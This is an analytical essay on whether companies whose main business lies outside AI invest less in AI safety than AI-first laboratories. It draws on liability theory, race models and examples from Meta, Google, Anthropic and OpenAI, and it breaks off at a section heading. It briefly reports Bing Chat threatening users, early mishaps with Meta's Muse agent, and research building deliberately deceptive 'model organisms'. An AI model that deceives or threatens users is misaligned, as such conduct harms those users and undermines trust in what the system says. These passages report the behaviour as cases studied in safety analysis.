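The seller to businesses spends the money and the advertising company doesn't, although they face the same risk. But the advertising company might still spend some of it. If the first $20 million achieved half the reduction in risk, cutting the chance to 1.5 percent, it would save $25 million and be worth spending on its own. The seller would also pay for the rest, provided that at least $55 million of its new profit depended on that additional spending.

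Neither company counts the damage that falls on other people. If the accident caused $50 billion of damage in total, the full project would prevent $500 million of expected damage, five times its cost, and the advertising company would still reject it. The seller approves it only because of the contracts. Under this rule, both companies would spend less than the public would want.

The answer also depends on L. The advertising company would go ahead if it stood to bear more than $9 billion. For comparison, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18.59 billion to settle claims about social media and teenagers' mental health.

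### What Meta wants from its models

*Who does AI safety regulation protect*, by Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, argues that one can "trace a line directly" from each large technology company's stance on AI safety to its financial incentives. It says Amazon, Google and Microsoft back closed models because controlling the models helps them sell computing power. But a company can take a stance on safety without spending much, so the pattern is weak evidence about safety spending. The investment firm also backs start-ups, so it has its own reasons to distrust rules that large companies favour.

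Meta's statements to its shareholders are better evidence. In October 2026 it said that AI was already bringing in "substantial incremental advertising revenue", according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. Meta credited its advertising models and its AI-based understanding of users with contributing to an 8.3 percent rise in clicks on Facebook advertisements. Conversions, the purchases and other actions advertisers want, rose by 15.7 percent. A manager who judges AI by these numbers can see the value of a better ranking model but has no comparable measure for a safety project.

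Muse, Meta's personal assistant, fits the premise less well because Meta is trying to build it into a new business. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was not "charging everyone up front" because it first wanted a large network of people and businesses using Muse (Global News, *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*, 2026). Susan Li, the finance chief, expects Meta's AI businesses to start adding revenue in 2027. She hopes selling to companies will provide a "new diversified recurring revenue stream" (Estrada, *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind*, 2026), but said this would take several years. The premise describes Meta fairly well today, but would no longer hold if these plans succeed.

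### Which safety research pays for itself

Some safety research makes a product better, so a company has reason to do it regardless of its views on risk. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to separate this research from the rest in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by type and assessed how much each type served three commercial goals: a good reputation, compliance with regulation, and a more useful model.

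Delaney and colleagues' clearest example of profitable safety research is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge which of a model's answers are more helpful, and further training makes such answers more likely. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also made chatbots much better at working out what users want. Robustness research, which tries to stop models from failing on strange or hostile inputs, is profitable because customers can then trust the models with more important work. It also prevents embarrassment, for which Delaney and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users soon after its launch while calling itself Sydney.

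Companies have a much weaker commercial case for three other kinds of safety research. Researchers build "model organisms", models that deceive or otherwise misbehave, to test whether safety techniques work on them. Multi-agent safety research addresses risks from interactions between AI systems. Research on safety by design aims to create systems that are safe from the start, for example because someone can prove how they will behave. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to pursue any of these, though multi-agent safety has probably become more valuable since 2024, now that companies sell agents that deal with other businesses. Stopping a model from seeking power can even make it less useful, because an agent that manages a supply chain, for example, has to plan ahead and pursue its objectives persistently.

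Much safety research adds little to the business of either an advertising company or a company that sells models. Two of the three companies in the study were AI-first laboratories, and they too neglected this research. The profitable safety research is useful to both groups, since Meta and OpenAI both want assistants that don't insult people. The low commercial value of much safety research is a good reason to expect too little of it everywhere, but it predicts a difference between the groups only if their customers reward safety differently.

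### Safety as a selling point

In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "businesses value trust and reliability". He argued that selling to them gives Anthropic and its customers the same interest in safety. Companies that serve consumers, he said, tend to sell their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. He was "not sure the incentives point toward the good way", but didn't claim that this had to end badly.

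Amodei has an interest in saying so, but a buyer partly supports his claim. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, said that customers pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. The pressure came especially from customers in finance and health care, where a leak or a wrong answer is expensive.

Kahn also gives the best evidence against the premise. In his judgement, Claude won business customers largely because it was better at the work they cared about, above all coding. The design company Figma picked it for the quality of its code. Microsoft started using Claude in its office assistant because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better than OpenAI's models. An IBM executive liked Claude but said that a coding tool built on it alone would probably have cost too much. None of these buyers mentioned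 safety. As models become more alike, buyers might choose between them on safety more often, but they might choose on price instead.

The safety these customers buy also differs from the safety the argument is about. A bank wants a model that follows instructions and keeps the bank's data private, but it has little reason to pay extra for research that reduces the chance of someone else using the same model to build a weapon. Some defences serve both purposes, since a model that resists a user's attempts to get past its safeguards is less likely to reveal company secrets or explain how to make a pathogen. Work on what much more capable models might do in a few years has no such benefit for customers, and they cannot check whether a supplier has done enough of it.

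Customers who can't check whether a supplier is safe may settle for one that looks safe. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to design safety tests that their own models will pass. In the spending rule, G could then come from a reassuring test report, leaving F close to zero.

Meta's first attempts to sell Muse to companies suggest that business buyers care at least about security. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) found that companies' security staff had no central view of what the agent could reach on employees' machines. Some companies restricted its access, according to Global News. Others worry about Meta's advertising business. Diego Lomanto of Writer, an AI company that would compete with Meta, told Marketing Brew's *Sizing up Meta's push into the crowded world of enterprise AI* that Meta needed a "separation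 between church and state" between that business and the platform it sells to companies. Jeremy Schulkin, of the marketing agency Hawke Media, doubted that Meta could be trusted to judge its own advertising. A model owned by an advertising company might never recommend that a client advertise on TikTok.

That is a small alignment problem created by an advertising business. But Kate Winick, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, pointed out in the same article that most businesses already work with Meta, whatever their managers think of it. If Meta loses few sales because of distrust, then distrust gives it little reason to spend on safety.

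### Clouds that sell to businesses and chatbots that carry advertisements

Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell to businesses on a far larger scale than any AI-first laboratory, and their cloud customers include companies with strict rules about data. In October 2026 OpenAI and Google announced that Google Cloud would offer OpenAI's models, including GPT-6 Astra. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads globally and sells GPT-6 Astra models* notes that customers in regulated industries will be able to use the models with Google's access controls and data management. If business demand leads companies to invest in safety, these three should be among the biggest investors.

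One reply is that a cloud company can meet much of that demand without doing any alignment research. It can sell controls over who uses a model and what data the model sees, and leave the model's behaviour to the supplier. This may be true of Amazon when it sells Claude, but it doesn't apply to Google when it sells Gemini, because Google is also the supplier.

Business customers can influence a company's safety spending even if they provide less than half of its revenue. A safer model is safer in every product that uses it, so one group of customers can pay for an improvement that protects everyone else. In the invented example, the advertising company fell $40 million short. If it opened a small cloud business and the project added more than $40 million to that business's profit, the company would approve the project, and users of its free service would benefit too. Meta's new business customers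 could therefore affect its safety spending long before they became its main source of revenue. In September, Meta (2026) called its enterprise platform the "next major pillar" of its business and promised that its products for companies would have security and privacy built in from the start.

AI-first laboratories have been moving in the other direction. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, and describes advertising as "one pillar" of the business alongside subscriptions and sales to companies. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 by 21 October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. The advertisements now appear in 89 countries,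 but only on the free plan and the low-priced Go plan.

OpenAI's advertising business is still small compared with Meta's. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI will book $2.5 billion of advertising this year, about 4 percent of what Meta earned from advertising in the third quarter alone. But ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and OpenAI now has the same reason as Meta to keep its free users talking. Anthropic has taken the opposite position. It ran Super Bowl commercials in February that mocked chatbots with advertisements, and Claude rose from 41st to 7th place in Apple's App Store, according to the blog post *AI Labs as Cultural Brands* (2026). This suggests consumers may reward a company they trust, though a Super Bowl commercial would probably have increased downloads whatever its message.

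Paying businesses and free users do differ, but that difference doesn't separate diversified companies from AI companies. By this measure, Google and Microsoft are close to Anthropic, and ChatGPT's free plan is close to Meta. The premise supports only a narrower prediction, that a company will invest less in safety if nearly all its users pay nothing and few of its customers are businesses that buy its models. Among the large American companies, only Meta fits that description, and that may change soon.

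### Late entry and speed

A company that is behind has strong reasons to release early. Users get used to a rival's product. If an assistant becomes more useful as more people and businesses join, as Zuckerberg believes is true of Muse, each month of delay also makes the eventual product less valuable. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, says companies have an incentive to "always rush out new products before the competitor does" (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*).

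Muse's first months look like an example. A security researcher found a serious flaw in its Mac app about two weeks after launch, and Meta fixed it within a day. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described employees' fears that the agent was mixing up conversations from different accounts. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reported that Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service.

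But Tegmark was talking about all AI companies, including the leaders. Having another main business also does not make a company late to AI. Google had owned DeepMind for six years when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020. When the Future of Life Institute graded eight developers in December 2025, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were the top three. Below them were the AI-first companies xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek and the diversified companies Meta and Alibaba. Most of those five were newer to frontier models than the top three. If lateness makes companies careless, it seems to do so at both AI-first and diversified companies.

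A late entrant also has to win over customers who already have a supplier. The companies that restricted Muse have other agents to choose from, so Meta may need to spend more on security than an established seller would. This pressure is weaker on the free service, where ten million people signed up within six weeks despite the early reports of flaws.

### Where safety researchers choose to work

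Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it cared too much about commercial products and too little about safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, gave a similar reason when he resigned in 2024, writing that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in *Senior Safety Researchers Departing AI Labs*, 2026). People like these can shape an employer's decisions as well as its research, because they notice problems and threaten to leave. A company that can't attract them has to do without that pressure or pay more for the same work.

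Delaney and colleagues found slight evidence of this in what companies publish. Anthropic wrote most of the papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Ordinary commercial incentives don't explain that very well, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history might. They also expect a good reputation for safety to help a company hire. If so, a company with an early lead can extend it, since safety researchers go where others already work.

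Both resignations, however, were from an AI-first laboratory. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned too, in February 2026, and wrote about how hard it was to "let our values govern our actions", according to the blog Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026). A preference for such employers also does not guarantee large safety teams. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, calls the industry's investment in safety staff "a rounding error" compared with the money spent on making models more powerful.

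Researchers who choose an employer for its purpose may still end up at a diversified company, because it can buy a laboratory that was founded for that purpose. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive in the founding of DeepMind, as it was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Google got a laboratory with that purpose when it bought DeepMind. Meta staffed its own laboratory by offering pay packages that attract talented people but don't select for those who worry about safety. The premise that researchers choose employers for their purpose therefore counts against Meta more than against Google. Both companies earn most of their money from advertising, so the difference comes from how each got its laboratory.

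## The case that diversified companies will invest as much or more

Google could buy a laboratory founded to reduce large-scale risks because search advertising had made it rich. People who expect diversified companies to invest heavily in safety cite this kind of wealth. A rich company has more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation. It can pay for safety research out of its profits, without persuading new investors. It already employs compliance lawyers, security engineers and product testers. It can also delay a model for some months because its core business still brings in money. The argument about lawsuits has the most theory behind it.

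### The judgment proof problem

A person or company is "judgment proof" if it can't pay everything a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses only $30,000. The victims bear the other $70,000, so the person who caused the harm has no financial reason to prevent that part.

A company in this position may take up activities that are too dangerous and then spend too little on making them safe. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then neglect the plant's safety, because the most the utility can lose is $100 million.

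In symbols, let x be the cost of the care a company takes, p(x) the chance of an accident given that care, D the damage and A the company's assets. The public is best off when the company chooses x to minimise

*x + p(x) × D*

If D is larger than A, a company that cares only about money will minimise x + p(x) × A instead. In the spending rule from the previous section, L is therefore the smaller of D and A. Shavell proves that when a company must pay for every accident it causes, it takes no care if its assets are small enough, and more care as its assets grow. Once it can pay for all the damage, extra wealth gives it no more reason to take care, unless it is especially averse to risk.

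In the earlier example, the advertising company rejected a $100 million project that would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, because it would bear only $5 billion of the damage. The example changes a good deal if the company is rich and would bear $20 billion, while a small laboratory facing the same accident is worth only $3 billion.

| | Rich company | Small laboratory |
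|---|---|---|
| Most it can lose | $20 billion | $3 billion |
| Expected losses avoided | $200 million | $30 million |
| Profit from extra sales | $10 million | $60 million |
| Cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| Result | Gain of $110 million | Loss of $10 million |

The rich company would spend the money even without any extra sales. The laboratory wouldn't, despite its contracts with safety-minded businesses.

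This result depends on the legal rule. The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless, and Shavell shows that this gives poorer companies a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose a court would accept the $100 million project as proper care. Without the project, the laboratory faces a 2 percent chance of losing $3 billion, an expected loss of $60 million. The project removes that liability even if the accident happens, and brings in another $60 million from contracts. The total benefit of $120 million exceeds the cost, so the laboratory goes ahead. But this works only if courts can decide what counts as proper care for a frontier model, and they have little past practice to go on.

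The model also leaves out risk aversion. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, shows that some people who can't pay in full for the harm they cause will take more care than some who can, if they are risk-averse enough. A founder whose whole fortune is in one laboratory might be one of them. Shavell (2005) notes that the parties in his later model are individuals, and expects many but not all of its conclusions to apply to firms.

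### Laboratories worth hundreds of billions

The leading AI-first laboratories are no longer small. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI developers could survive a $20 billion liability, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover. He had no doubt that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, each with net assets in the hundreds of billions. He thought most start-ups, including Mistral and Cohere, would probably go bankrupt. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but thought both might be able to raise the money.

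Trout used valuations of $300 billion for OpenAI and about $60 billion for Anthropic. The price of Microsoft's stake in October 2025 implied a value of about $500 billion for OpenAI, and Anthropic's offer price in November 2026 implied about $1.1 trillion. A $20 billion liability would be less than 2 percent of Anthropic's value at that price. In the invented example, a laboratory with $60 million in profit from safety-minded customers approves the project once it has $4 billion at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic passed that point long ago. Wealth beyond the size of the damage adds no further incentive, so Alphabet's larger fortune gives it no extra reason to prevent a $20 billion accident.

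A high valuation does not mean that a company has the cash to pay damages, however. Alphabet could pay $20 billion from about eight weeks of its 2025 profit. A laboratory might have to raise the money by selling shares just after an accident had frightened investors. Trout points out that much of a young AI company's value lies in ideas and staff. Creditors can't easily sell ideas, and the staff can leave for a competitor, since California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. After an accident at Anthropic, Google and Amazon might also claim money alongside the victims, because Anthropic has made spending commitments to both companies.

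A laboratory's rich shareholders would not necessarily pay either. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose its shares but would not normally owe the victims anything. Shavell suggests making other parties liable too, and argues that this reduces risk if they have assets and can control the company's actions. Amazon has plenty of assets, but it has no vote at Anthropic.

The argument still works for smaller companies. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups that sell AI legal advice to thousands of people at little cost and could not cover even a fraction of the damage from a systematic error. Among model developers, Mistral may be in a similar position. Alphabet and the leading laboratories, though, now differ mostly in how easily they could pay for damage they cause.

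### Harm beyond any company's worth

A pandemic that began with a misused model could cause more damage than any company could pay for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a $100 million project lowers the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by one in 100,000. The public would save $200 million on average, so the project is worth doing. Meta can lose no more than its value of about $1.8 trillion, so it would save at most $18 million, and Anthropic at most $11 million. Neither would approve the project on those grounds. With the earlier sales figures added, Meta's total would be $28 million and Anthropic's $71 million, so Anthropic, the AI-first laboratory, would come closer to covering the project's cost.

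No company could pay full damages for the largest harms, so being rich gives a company only slightly more reason to prevent them. The liability argument is strongest for accidents that cost between a few billion and a few hundred billion dollars, and weakest for the disasters that worry alignment researchers most, some of which might leave no one alive to bring a lawsuit.

Nuclear power has the same problem, and governments dealt with it by requiring insurance. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed a similar system for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a cap set well above what they could pay themselves, and would have to insure against that liability. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in the idea. Shavell had already identified its main weakness, which is that an insured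 company may take less care if the insurer can't observe how careful it is.

### What the companies say about their incentives

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called on the AI industry to slow down, and Mark Zuckerberg replied in a post on X on 15 September 2026 that companies' own incentives made this unnecessary. "Every lab has the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely at whatever pace that requires, he wrote (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He argued that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", and that companies are liable if their systems cause harm. As an example, he said Meta had held back Muse for several months to work on safety and security, without asking other laboratories to wait (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate,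 rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026).

Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI unit, put more weight on the law. He wrote that "labs face significant liability if their models cause harm", according to Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*.

Both men were talking about every laboratory, so their argument supports the claim that diversified companies will invest as much as the others, but not that they will invest more. The commercial reason to invest also covers only the safety that customers want for themselves. Protecting everyone else depends on liability, which motivates a company only to the extent that it believes an accident is likely. In October, Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that he was close to the view that AI "can be engineered with normal guardrails" and declined to estimate the chance that it leads to mass destruction, The Irish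 Times reports. A chief executive who thinks that chance is tiny will see little to gain from reducing it, even if the company could lose a great deal.

Zuckerberg also promised to devote most of Meta's computing power to serving people rather than to "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. If Meta keeps this promise, it may avoid one of the more dangerous uses of its chips, although computing power used to run a chatbot is not safety investment. The promise is easier for Meta to keep than it would be for an AI laboratory, since Meta already makes its money from serving users.

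Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has a similar view. He said in September that companies shouldn't release products they aren't confident are safe, and that the market would hold them to account. Microsoft's Satya Nadella has been closer to Amodei. Asianet Newsable counts him among those who want progress to be more deliberate and focused on safety, but not halted.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon state their policies more formally in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve such documents and found that most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development. A company might write this way because it trusts its own incentives and sees no need for firmer promises, or because it wants to keep its options open, so the frameworks can't show whether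 the incentives are working.

### Money, staff and time

Profits make safety research affordable. The $100 million project in the example would have cost Alphabet less than 0.1 percent of its 2025 net income. Size may also help. Trout notes that safety research has high fixed costs and that much of the benefit goes to competitors who didn't pay for it. A company that can use one safety technique in a search engine, a cloud service and an office assistant spreads the cost over more products and keeps more of the benefit.

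But diversified companies also have to please investors. In May 2026 Meta cut 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, after Wall Street pressed it to justify its capital expenditure. Zuckerberg later told employees that Meta's share price would be higher without its spending on AI, according to Newsquawk's *Meta (META) CEO Zuckerberg says in internal town hall*. So he can spend heavily on something investors dislike, as this argument assumes, but he has used that freedom mainly to buy computing power and recruit people to build models. Meta's free cash flow is now negative, so a safety team has to compete with data centres for money, as it would at a laboratory.

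Meta made the argument about existing staff before it created its current AI unit. In *On AI, Progress and Vigilance Can Go Hand in Hand* (2024), Meta said that its long experience with AI helped it build safeguards into products from the beginning and test them by attacking them (red-teaming). This is plausible for security and privacy, where the skills carry over, but less plausible for alignment, in which ad reviewers, for example, have no training.

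Managers may also ignore the safety staff they have. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who worked on safety at Meta, testified in August 2026 that product changes happened only if Mark Zuckerberg ordered them. "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months," he said (Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026)). Béjar is a long-standing critic of Meta and last worked there in 2021. Even so, his account suggests that a large company can do safety work very quickly, but that the size of its safety staff doesn't determine whether it does.

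The safety frameworks provide similar evidence. Large companies routinely employ internal auditors, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks no credit for involving them. They found that only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail, while Microsoft mentioned a related role without much detail. Some of these companies may do more than their frameworks describe.

Meta can delay releases of Muse because it can survive without the product, which brings in little money so far. An AI-first laboratory has to keep selling models to cover its bills, and Anthropic owes its cloud suppliers minimum payments even if a release is late. But a company that can wait may still not want to. According to a headline in Shopifreaks' *Meta News & Updates* (2026), Zuckerberg pushed Muse out despite safety concerns after an agent from a start-up called Instinct became popular. A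 headline is weak evidence, but it fits what Zuckerberg told investors about needing a large network early.

### What social media penalties did to Meta

If lawsuits and scandals make rich companies careful, Meta should have become careful long before it built Muse. Its August 2026 settlement with nearly every US state resolved claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children and had hidden the risks. Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026) reports that Meta will pay $12.7 billion of the main sum over ten years, and the other $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube make comparable payments. The guaranteed part comes to $1.27 billion a year, or two to three days of Meta's 2025 revenue.

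Florida refused to join the settlement, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payouts "peanuts" compared with the harm. Meta's shares closed about 1 percent higher on the day of the announcement, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. The settlement didn't seem to bother users much either, as Muse, launched within weeks of the settlement, became the most downloaded app in the US on both Apple and Android phones.

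The rise in the share price is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only that the settlement didn't disappoint investors, who had known about the lawsuits since 2023 and may have feared something worse. Meta also faces other claims. New Mexico, which went to trial separately, won $942 million in penalties and other awards, and 1,200 school districts still have cases against Meta and other platforms.

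Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt told the court that the company was sensitive to the risks to teenagers, tried to address them and did not deceive the public (Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026)). After the settlement, Meta called a safe experience for teenagers "an absolute imperative" and said it was building on longstanding efforts.

The terms of the settlement make a better case for liability than either statement. Meta agreed to two-hour daily limits that only a parent can lift, and to stop sending children push notifications during school hours. Meta sells its users' attention, so these limits reduce what it has to sell. An independent auditor will assess whether the measures work, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The judge in New Mexico also ordered restrictions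 on AI chatbots. So the lawsuits changed the product, even if the payments were small for a company of Meta's size.

They took a long time to do it. US law has protected platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, and lawyers in one Los Angeles case got around this by treating the apps as defective products (Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026)). A company that expects years of protection will count only part of the harm it causes. In the invented example, the rich company approves the safety project only if it expects to pay more than 45 percent of the $20 billion. An AI disaster might be easier to prove than a slow decline in teenagers' mental health, because it could be sudden and have one obvious cause. But if a criminal had misused the model, the developer would presumably blame the criminal.

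Lawsuits can discourage research that would reveal a danger. A CNBC article reproduced in Currier (2026) describes how Meta hired social scientists more than a decade ago to study its services' effects on users, and their work became a liability in the trials. An AI company that tests its models for dangerous capabilities also creates a record that could be used against it in court. Under a negligence rule, the company still has a reason to run the tests, since it may have to show a court that it took proper care, but its lawyers may worry about what the tests will find.

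## The case that competition, leaders and law matter more than the core business

People who think a company's core business explains little about its safety investment usually start from pressures that affect every AI developer. Lawyers, for example, can discourage safety tests at Anthropic as easily as at Meta. On this view, safety investment depends more on how close a company's competitors are, what its leaders believe about the risk, and what the law requires.

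At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange to introduce a model of two competing firms. Google's main business is advertising, while Anthropic's is selling AI models. Both men still favored a pause if their rivals also paused, although neither had to act on his answer.

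### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

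A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it d/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

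*s = µ / (e × n)*

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5. Cutting safety by another 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by one percentage point, which would add 0.005 to its expected payoff, but the extra risk would lower that payoff by the same amount.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
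|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

Extra teams lower safety because each team becomes less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making its own AI more dangerous. The advantage from skimping on safety stays the same. A higher µ raises safety, because differences in skill then matter more than anything a team can gain by taking risks.

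When everyone knows how capable each team is, a narrower lead makes the leader choose a lower level of safety. Suppose the leader is ahead by G and chooses a safety level of s. The second team can win only by being less safe than the leader by more than G, so its AI would avoid disaster with a probability of at most s − G. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once e × s is no more than G, so the leader can choose *s = G / e* without being overtaken. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, it chooses 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 90 percent.

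Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster in this two-team example is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent when neither team knows its own or the other's capability. More teams usually mean more danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

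None of these formulas includes the source of a team's money. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but if the two teams differed, the e in G / e would be the second team's enmity, because the formula describes when that team gives up. The leader's safety would then depend on how badly its closest rival wants to win, so a careful laboratory with a desperate competitor could end up less safe than a careless one with a large lead.

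The model probably exaggerates the danger for ordinary product releases. It assumes a race with a single finish, while companies release one AI model after another and can recover from coming second. It also assumes that each increment of safety slows development by the same amount. But it fits one recent change well. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their pledges to pause, and some of them cited competitors.

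### When companies can cooperate

Companies that would all prefer a slower race might agree to one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked when this is likely. In their model, two companies each choose whether to develop AI responsibly. A company does so if

*p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d*

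where p is the chance that the other company is responsible too. The payoffs are a if both are responsible, b if the company is responsible alone, c if it is careless alone, and d if both are careless. Cooperation becomes more likely as p, a or b rises, or as c or d falls.

In an invented example, a company gains 10 if both it and its rival are responsible, 0 if only it is, 8 if only the rival is, and 4 if neither is. It will be responsible only if it thinks its rival is more than 67 percent likely to be responsible too. Close competition increases the gain from being careless alone. If that gain rises from 8 to 9, the company needs to be more than 80 percent confident in its rival, and at 10 or above no level of confidence is enough. A fine or a lawsuit reduces the gain. If it falls to 5, about 44 percent confidence is enough.

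Askell and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why drug companies, which also gain from being first, don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures are weaker in AI, partly because customers can't tell how safe a model is. Askell and colleagues also acknowledged that companies entering a market late often do better than the first, which would give companies less reason to hurry.

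### What newer models add

The case for diversified companies relies partly on their wealth, but *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) suggests that wealth can increase the risk. In its model, firms racing to build AGI, an AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, divide limited resources between speed and safety. More money per firm always brings AGI sooner. If there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the money on safety. Above a certain number of firms, extra money raises the risk. In a crowded field, Alphabet's profits might therefore do less for safety than the previous argument claims.

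Beyond that point, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that when the winner gains a large advantage, players go ahead "regardless of how large the catastrophe is".

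*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible when the leading model gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by slowing down. Each firm can watch the other and respond, so a firm that pauses need not lose the market to its rival permanently.

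Secrecy weakens this restraint, because a firm that can hide its newest model until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, since the two results concern different kinds of information. Knowing that a rival is close behind tempts a company to cut corners, but seeing that the rival has slowed down makes it safer to slow down too.

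Companies may also have a reason to delay a release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI now or test it privately first. The first to release gains lasting market share, so both may release too early, sometimes only because each expects the other to. But if private tests show little and the two systems are very similar, a firm may wait for its rival's release to reveal the dangers. It then avoids a bad release without spending anything on safety research.

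### What leaders believe

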